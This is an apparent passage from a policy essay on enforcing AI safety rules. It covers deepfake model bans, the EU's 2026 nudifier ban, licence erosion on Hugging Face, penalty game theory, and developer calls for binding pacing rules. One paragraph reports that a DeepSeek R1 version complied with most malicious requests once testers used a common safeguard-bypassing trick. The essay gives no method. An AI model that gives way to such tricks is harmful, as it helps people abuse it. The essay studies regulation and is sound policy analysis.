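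Payment processors pushed Civitai to ban several kinds of extreme content. The site also stopped people from earning money on depictions of real people and made these harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from 23 May 2025, 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness.

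Civitai partly attributed the ban to new American and European AI rules, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The outlet had also been publishing critical reports about the site for some time. Payment companies were pressing Civitai too, and they probably mattered most, because the site had changed its rules under their pressure before and now stood to lose its main way of charging users.

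The ban moved part of the supply elsewhere. 404 Media (2025) reported that many creators took their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, under pressure from payment processors, that site also restricted pornography and celebrity models. Other users organised on the chat service Discord to save the banned models. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

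Five thousand is about a seventh of the number of models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Most of the models may therefore have become harder for casual visitors to find, which helps because many of the people who download them are casual visitors. But the archive could preserve the most popular models, and nobody can count the copies on private computers.

### The EU ban of December 2026

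Since 2 December 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned providers from marketing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Using a system professionally to make such material is also illegal. This AI Act ban does not cover purely personal use, though criminal law may.

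The regulation makes some allowance for open models. Developers have to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that need no significant technical modification. Their duties when misuse is reported depend partly on how they released the system. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the result as a new system. This is fair to the original developers, but the person who becomes liable is the hardest to find. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding the original developers liable for every misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

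Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the general-purpose model duties. The chance of being fined is much less of a deterrent than the size of the fine. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and many countries have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for AI supervision by March 2026. The Austrian Green party complained in *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) that Austria still had no responsible authority on the day the ban began. Germany was better prepared, with more than 40 new posts at its AI supervisory agency.

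On the morning the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" websites, which undress people in uploaded photographs, were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture, chosen to avoid using a real person's photo. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the picture showed nobody real, the test does not prove that the sites broke the law. But their main safeguard seemed to be a box in which users confirmed that they had consent, which cannot stop anyone willing to lie.

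*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that only one of the ten leading nudification sites seemed to have gone offline, and that it was governed by Estonian law. One site is very little evidence, though deterrence predicts that an operator within easy reach of an EU authority will leave first. Operators elsewhere have less to fear. In October the sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU out of more than 38 million worldwide, so losing every EU visitor would reduce their traffic by only about a sixth.

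On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Mantzarlis found that nudifier sites relied on Google and the web-services company Cloudflare, and that the platform behind one site had advertised on Meta.

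In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommend going further by imposing legal duties on payment providers, web hosts and companies that register domain names. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. For many of the 50, the search found only a page naming the member or an old search result, but eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. They conclude that most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

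Supply fell on Civitai, moved partly to other hosts, and continued on the nudifier sites. A further fall in celebrity models might not mean much, because a nudifier needs only one photograph, not a model trained on the victim. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. If they run their own copies, Alibaba cannot switch them off. Even if the tools survive, enforcement may still reduce the number of visitors by removing the sites from search results and cutting off their payments. A test on the first day is too early to show whether it will.

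### Model cards, licences and safety reports

Most open-model developers have nothing to do with deepfakes, and they already have a norm about documentation. A model card describes how a developer trained and tested a model and what its limits are. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Only 44 per cent of the models on the site had a card, but those models received about 90 per cent of the downloads.

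The model cards were often incomplete. About three-quarters had something in the section on training, compared with 17 per cent for limitations and 15 per cent for evaluation. The norm seems to be that a serious model should have a card that helps people use the model, but this hardly extends to telling them what could go wrong. Concern for reputation would produce the same pattern, since instructions attract users and a list of failures may put them off.

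In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinde and Kleinberg (2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descended from one another. As developers built on each other's modified models, the model cards that document them became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who spends an evening adapting a model has little reason to write pages about it, and the original developer's warnings can get lost.

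Licences lose their restrictions in a similar way. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted "responsible AI" licences, which forbid certain harmful uses. Laufer and colleagues found that modified models tended to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, often in violation of the original terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application.

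Anyone can detect such a breach by comparing two licence labels, so poor visibility doesn't explain these breaches. Many people probably never read the original licence, and others may have assumed that anything free to download is free to use. The figures concern licence terms and don't show that anyone put the models to a forbidden use, but they suggest that developers rarely enforce these terms and that peers rarely object when someone drops them.

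Chinese open-weight developers publish a lot about how they build their models but usually less about severe risks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that covered testing and transparency. But METR's 2025 list of twelve companies with safety frameworks included no Chinese companies, although Zhipu AI had promised a framework at the Seoul summit.

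DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with an article in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the model's safety as moderate and found that it was much safer with an additional risk-control system. That system runs on DeepSeek's service, so people who download the weights have to build their own. The same month, a US government evaluation found that a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The American agency had an interest in that comparison, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the test.

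The *Nature* article suggests one way to influence laboratories that foreign regulators can hardly fine. A journal's reviewers can ask for safety results, and a laboratory that wants scientific recognition has a reason to provide them, but only while it wants to publish in that journal.

### File sharers and security researchers

File sharing in Sweden shows how people who are hard to police can respond to legal pressure. In April 2009 a Swedish law let copyright holders ask a court to make internet providers identify the people behind addresses used for illegal file sharing. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. In the first six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent. The effects then almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement.

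Some Swedish internet providers stopped keeping the records that would have identified their customers. The first case under the law, which five audiobook publishers brought in 2009, did not end until December 2012. File sharers could therefore see that their risk was smaller than they had feared.

Svensson and Larsson (2012), in *Intellectual property law compliance in Europe*, surveyed about a thousand Swedes aged 15 to 25 before the file-sharing law took effect and again some months afterwards. The respondents reported sharing files less often, but the social norms around file sharing were as permissive as before, so once the fear of the law faded, they had no other reason to keep sharing less.

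In the 1990s many security researchers published software flaws as soon as they found them, because companies often ignored private reports. Companies complained that this helped criminals, and some threatened to sue. Researchers and companies gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company a fixed time to repair it before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, set its period at 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero chose 90 days in 2014. No general law required any of this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which obliges manufacturers to have a disclosure policy, came only in 2024.

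In a 2016 survey by a US government agency, 92 per cent of researchers said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. The respondents had volunteered, so the true share is probably lower. Some people break the norm by selling unreported flaws to brokers, who pay well. One broker offered $1 million in 2015 for a way into Apple's iPhone software.

Coordinated disclosure relied on incentives as well as goodwill. The deadline gave researchers an informal sanction, because they could make a flaw public if the company did nothing. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Researchers also benefited, because they could still publish under their own names, often with the company's thanks, and such credit helps in finding work.

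Unlike security researchers, Swedish file sharers earned no respect from their friends by obeying the law, which required them to give up something they enjoyed. The law also came from outside, on behalf of an industry many of them disliked, whereas security researchers had worked out their own rules with the companies over many years. The severity of the penalty mattered less than whether following the rule earned people the standing they wanted among their peers.

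Like the security researchers, named developers of open models want credit and expect to deal with the same colleagues again. They could adopt a similar norm of giving outside testers a fixed period with a model before publishing its weights. The timing would have to differ from that for software, because a software company can repair a flaw after release, but a developer cannot repair copies of a model that others have already downloaded. Developers would also lose more by waiting when a rival might release first.

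People who upload deepfake models are closer to the file sharers. When Civitai banned their work, they organised to save it, which suggests that the ban changed where they published but not their view of the practice.

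## How enforcement and norms strengthen or weaken each other

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws, which is supported by both a norm and an informal sanction, has lasted. Sweden's file-sharing law relied only on fear of punishment and soon lost its effect. Deterrence and norms may therefore achieve more together than either does alone. But a penalty can also weaken a norm, and a law that few people agree with may go unenforced.

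### A penalty that makes trust worthwhile

In the earlier game between two developers, a law could persuade both to test without a fine, because a developer that trusted its rival did best by testing too. That changes if rushing alone pays better. Suppose that both developers still get 4 if both test and 2 if both rush. A developer that tests alone still gets 0, but one that rushes alone now gets 5. If p is the probability that the rival tests, the expected payoffs are:

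testing = 4p

rushing = 5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 3p

A developer would do better by testing only if p, the probability that its rival tests, were above 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a developer that is certain its rival will test gets 5 by rushing and 4 by testing, so no official statement about what developers should do will change its choice.

If the state imposes an expected penalty of f on rushing, the payoff from rushing falls to 2 + 3p − f, and testing becomes the better choice when p is above 2 − f.

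| Expected penalty for rushing | Testing pays more if the rival's probability of testing is above |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Testing never pays more |
| 1.25 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1.75 | 25% |
| 2 | 0% |

With a penalty of 1.5 for rushing, a developer that thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to test still rushes, because testing brings 1.6 and rushing 1.7. If a shared code of practice raises that estimate to 60 per cent, testing brings 2.4 and rushing 2.3, so the developer tests. Without the penalty, the developer would rush even with the code in place.

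The penalty of 1.5 is not enough by itself either. If each developer expects the other to rush, both rush, incur the penalty and end up with 0.5, which is worse than having no law. A state that can't rely on developers expecting each other not to rush needs a penalty of at least 2.

If both developers test, neither pays the penalty and each gets a payoff of 4 instead of 2. A developer that cares only about its own payoff can therefore have good reason to ask the state to penalize rushing, as long as its rival faces the same penalty.

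### Reassurance for companies that already comply

Managers who spend money on compliance may feel foolish if their competitors save money by cheating. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has written of people's "desire not to be suckered". Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of people would comply with any regulation and 5 per cent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 per cent would comply as long as the state caught and punished the 5 per cent.

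Bowles was giving an official's impression. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), who cite both men in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American facilities in eight industries. They chose eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised in 2000, with punishments up to multimillion-dollar fines and prison, and telephoned the person in charge of environmental compliance at other facilities in the same industry and area as each case. Four-fifths of those they called agreed to take part, and about 70 per cent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

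Only 42 per cent recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 per cent remembered a fine on some other company. About 63 per cent said they had taken action after hearing of another company's punishment, most often by reviewing their existing environmental programme. About a third had installed new equipment.

Managers who thought detection and fines more likely were no more likely to have taken these steps, which suggests that fear was not the motive. Managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of the companies already meant to comply. News of a penalty reminded them to check that their staff were following the rules, and reassured them that cheats got caught. When interviewers told respondents the punishment in their industry's case, 85 per cent thought it reasonable, and most of those who objected thought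 it too lenient.

The evidence for reassurance is weaker than the evidence for reminders. Nobody asked the managers whether they would have complied less if their competitors had gone unpunished, and a manager may approve of a rival's fine just because it hurts the rival. The survey also compared current perceptions of risk with action that might have happened years earlier, when the managers may have been more afraid. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave environmental managers hypothetical choices and found that they did respond, about equally, to the size and likelihood of fines, and that corporate culture also mattered.

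For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers at 35 chemical and electroplating plants. They found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single penalty. Small and medium-sized companies worried about penalties far more than large ones did. By contrast, the main finding of their later trucking study is its title, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009).

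American environmental enforcement was more than 25 years old at the time of the survey, so managers could assume that the state punished serious offenders. AI developers can't assume this yet. Thornton and colleagues suggest that individual penalties may matter more in the early years of a programme, and AI law is in that stage now. So far, careful developers have little assurance that the state will punish offenders. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex produced no public decision, so OpenAI's rivals still don't know whether California will hold a company to its own framework.

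### Escalating enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposed a way to punish companies that cheat without treating every company as a cheat. In their scheme, a regulator begins with persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator moves up a "pyramid" of warnings, civil fines, prosecution and finally loss of the company's licence, and moves back down if the company starts to cooperate. The threat of severe penalties gives companies a reason to respond to persuasion, and starting gently preserves the goodwill of those that meant to comply anyway.

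Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI starts with technical talks and can escalate to the withdrawal of a model, while California's SB 53 provides few steps between a conversation and a lawsuit.

Ayres and Braithwaite also favoured "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them and the state punishes breaches. Under SB 53, companies write their own rules and the state punishes breaches, but no regulator approves the rules. A regulator that had to approve OpenAI's framework might have noticed the ambiguous sentence about safeguards before the company released a model under it.

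Critics doubt that companies respond to a regulator as predictably as the pyramid requires. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that competition and a company's own culture may influence it more than the regulator's most recent action. They also pointed out that starting at the bottom of the pyramid is unwise if the first breach could be a catastrophe. This objection applies especially to AI laws, which exist largely to prevent rare, severe accidents. A regulator could reasonably use the pyramid for a late report but skip most of it for a developer that has lost control of a model.

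The toughest penalties, at the top of the pyramid, also need political support. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), Christine Parker studied Australia's competition regulator, which was trying to treat price-fixing cartels as a serious wrong when many business people disagreed. Gentle enforcement failed to convey that the offence was serious, while tough enforcement provoked complaints that the regulator was a bully. An American regulator that tried to block an AI model could meet the same reaction.

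Escalation may also depend on whether companies think the regulator treats them fairly. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* notes that researchers have mostly tested the effects of fair treatment on individuals who deal with the police, and much less often on corporations.

### When a fine works like a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels per child, then about $3, if they came more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. At the centres with the fine, late arrivals rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level. The centres dropped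 the fine after twelve weeks, but late arrivals stayed at the higher level.

One explanation is crowding out. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and that some may have feared the centre would turn their child away. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was a few dollars. In that case, lateness increased because the expected penalty fell, as Becker's model would predict. This also explains why lateness did not fall when the fine ended, because parents already knew how tolerant the centres were.

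Later evidence is mixed. Holmås and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?*, studied Norwegian fines on the owners of care homes that were slow to accept patients from hospital. Patients stayed in hospital longer where the fines applied, which suggests crowding out. But Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior*, found that video-rental customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time, though the effect faded quickly. Swiss cantons' token fines for not voting also do not seem to have crowded out the motivation to vote, since turnout fell when the cantons abolished both the fines and the duty to vote.

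*Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2026) models how honour and stigma interact with material incentives. People earn respect for good behaviour partly because others infer that they chose it freely, and a penalty can weaken that inference. A developer that publishes its test results voluntarily looks responsible, but once a law requires publication, the same developer may only look obedient.

Suppose that in the two-developer game, disapproval from staff and customers already lowers a developer's payoff from rushing by 1.2. Testing is then the better choice if the developer thinks the probability that its rival will test is above 80 per cent. A new fine with an expected cost of 0.5 raises the total penalty to 1.7 and lowers that threshold to 30 per cent. But if the fine makes rushing look like an ordinary business expense and halves the disapproval, the total is only 1.1 and the threshold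 rises to 90 per cent, so the fine makes testing less likely. A fine with an expected cost of 1.5 would make testing more likely even if it halved the disapproval, because the total would be 2.1.

A fine for breaking an AI safety law should preserve more of the stigma than the day-care fine did, because the Attorney General has to allege in public that a company broke the law, while the day-care centres added their fine to the monthly bill without accusing anyone. A developer that gains $20 million by skipping an evaluation could still see a maximum fine of $1 million as a price. The closest thing to crowding out on record so far is Microsoft's move to less frequent framework reviews, which the EU Code's lower standard caused, not a fine.

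### Laws too far ahead of norms

Small fines can look like prices, but very severe ones can also fail, as Kahan explained in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). Police officers, prosecutors, judges and jurors share their society's norms. When a law condemns conduct much more harshly than they do, they avoid enforcing it, and people take the lack of enforcement as a sign that the conduct is acceptable. Kahan's examples include early attempts to impose tough penalties for domestic violence and drink-driving. A milder penalty that officials are willing to use can shift opinion a little, which then makes a tougher one enforceable.

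Kahan's advice and the day-care experiment seem to conflict because they concern norms of different strength. Most parents in Haifa already came on time, so there was an established norm for a small fine to weaken. Kahan was writing about laws meant to build a norm that is still weak. For AI, this suggests that a low penalty is riskier for practices developers already follow, such as disclosing test results, than for new ones, such as delaying research.

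*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) presents a mathematical model of law enforcement that includes the people who might report an offence. Each person chooses how to behave and then meets a partner at random. People do worse when their behaviour differs from their partner's, and everyone suffers from other people's bad behaviour. The law sets a limit, and anyone caught above it pays a fine and has to come down to the limit. A law-abiding person therefore gains by reporting a partner who breaks the law, but lawbreakers do not report one another.

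A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a stricter law can reduce enforcement. Suppose 80 of 100 companies obey a rule, and half of those would report a business partner who broke it. A company that breaks the rule then faces a 40 per cent chance that its next partner will report it. If the legislature tightens the rule so far that only 20 companies obey, that chance drops to 10 per cent. Some of the 20 may then decide that obeying is no longer worthwhile, which would lower the chance of being reported even further.

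Stanford News (2014) illustrates the problem with a supply chain in which an honest company pays value-added tax while its competitor evades it. In their summary of the work, Acemoglu and Jackson contrast Greece, where people evaded about 30 per cent of taxes in 2011, with Britain, where they evaded 7 per cent. Greeks who saw evasion as normal had little reason to report it. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the model but doesn't test it. Acemoglu and Jackson also point to smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later reached offices as norms changed.

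American AI laws have so far tightened gradually, from California's to those of New York and Illinois. On this theory, SB 53 should be fairly easy to enforce, because the staff of large developers already regarded safety frameworks as normal. But smoking norms took decades to change, and AI developers release stronger models every few months, so a legislature that waits for opinion inside the companies to shift may act too late to prevent an accident.

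### Developers and staff who ask for binding rules

By 2026 some of that opinion went further than the law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A developer in the game with a penalty reasons the same way, accepting a fine on itself because its rivals face it too.

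Employees of leading AI companies made a similar argument in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them eventually signed. It warns that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

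The statement asks for the means to slow down without proposing a particular law or penalty, but it could still affect expectations. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A developer whose staff want to slow down learns from the signatures that its rivals' staff do too. But staff do not decide when their companies release models, so the list may have raised developers' trust in one another only slightly.

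In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised that the company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. But he wrote that limits on the rate of progress would need coordination among companies, some of it legally difficult without government support. Later that month, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

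In November Amodei asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the most advanced models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

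Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. No law required it either. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore evidence that a developer will accept some competitive disadvantage without the threat of a penalty, although Anthropic was asking Congress for a law at the time and had good reason to look sincere.

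Anthropic's other voluntary step gives a rough idea of how long a company can wait while competing with others. When a model advances the frontier, the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using it for research on better models. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait four to six times as long on everyone. If he is right about what safety requires, the wait Anthropic has adopted out of conviction alone is at most a quarter as long as it needs to be.

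David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but also does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

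A company will ask for rules that bind its rivals whether it wants protection from them or assurance about their conduct, so the request alone doesn't reveal its motive. The details of the rules are better evidence. Fixed costs such as audits favour large companies if the law has no size threshold. SB 53 has a revenue threshold, which answers much of Sacks's objection in California. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly delay the leaders and give others time to catch up.

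Amodei's position on other laws also does not fit well with regulatory capture. An incumbent usually wants one federal law that replaces stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. However, a company can propose strict terms that it does not expect Congress to pass. The proposals will be easier to judge once there is a bill, since lobbyists may privately try to weaken terms that their chief executive publicly supported.

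Sacks had raised a different objection in September, when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One answer is that, in the game, a developer that tests alone gets nothing. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that this is too pessimistic for short pauses, but it is more plausible for long ones, particularly if some rivals would never stop voluntarily, as Karnofsky believes.

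Congress had passed none of this by early December. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects passage to become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though the White House may still resist.

### Staff who report breaches

Employees who act on their norms can strengthen enforcement more directly by reporting misconduct than by signing letters. They know whether a team skipped a test or ignored a warning. If they think such conduct is wrong and report it, a sanction becomes more likely.

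In the game with a penalty, suppose the fine is 6. If the state has a 15 per cent chance of imposing it, the expected penalty is 0.9, and a developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. If reports from staff raise that chance to 25 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 1.5 with no change in the fine, and a developer does better by testing if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test. Rival companies that know about the reports will also expect one another to be more careful.

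SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

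These limits matter because someone else, such as an engineer who runs the training computers, may be the first to notice a danger and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and independent evaluators, to whom OpenAI's three dismissed employees had allegedly passed information. An employee who wants SB 53's protection is safer reporting to the state.

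If Acemoglu and Jackson's model applies here, staff will report a breach through these channels when most of those around them obey the rule and they have not broken it themselves. The second condition may be hard to meet in a safety team, because the people who know that an evaluation was too short may be the ones who ran it. Staff will also report few breaches of a rule they regard as pointless paperwork. An employee may risk a career to report a skipped test for biological weapons, but not to report a summary published three days late.

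Many employees seem to take the larger risks seriously. VandeHei and Allen describe reporting from November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Such employees have strong reasons to speak up. But much of what worries them may be legal, since SB 53 does not forbid a company to train a dangerous model. The state may therefore have no violation to punish when a whistleblower reports a danger.

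Employees can also put pressure on developers through their choice of employer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is an informal sanction, because a developer with poor practices loses skilled people. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value. Even candidates who answer honestly can't base their choice on tests that neither company has disclosed.

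Embedded evaluators would reduce the burden on individual employees, because they would have similar access and could report incidents as part of their job, without putting it at risk. But they would still depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff will be more willing to do so if earlier reports have led to action. This will make California's coming figures on whistleblower reports hard to interpret, since a low number could mean either that developers are following the rules or that employees do not expect the state to act.
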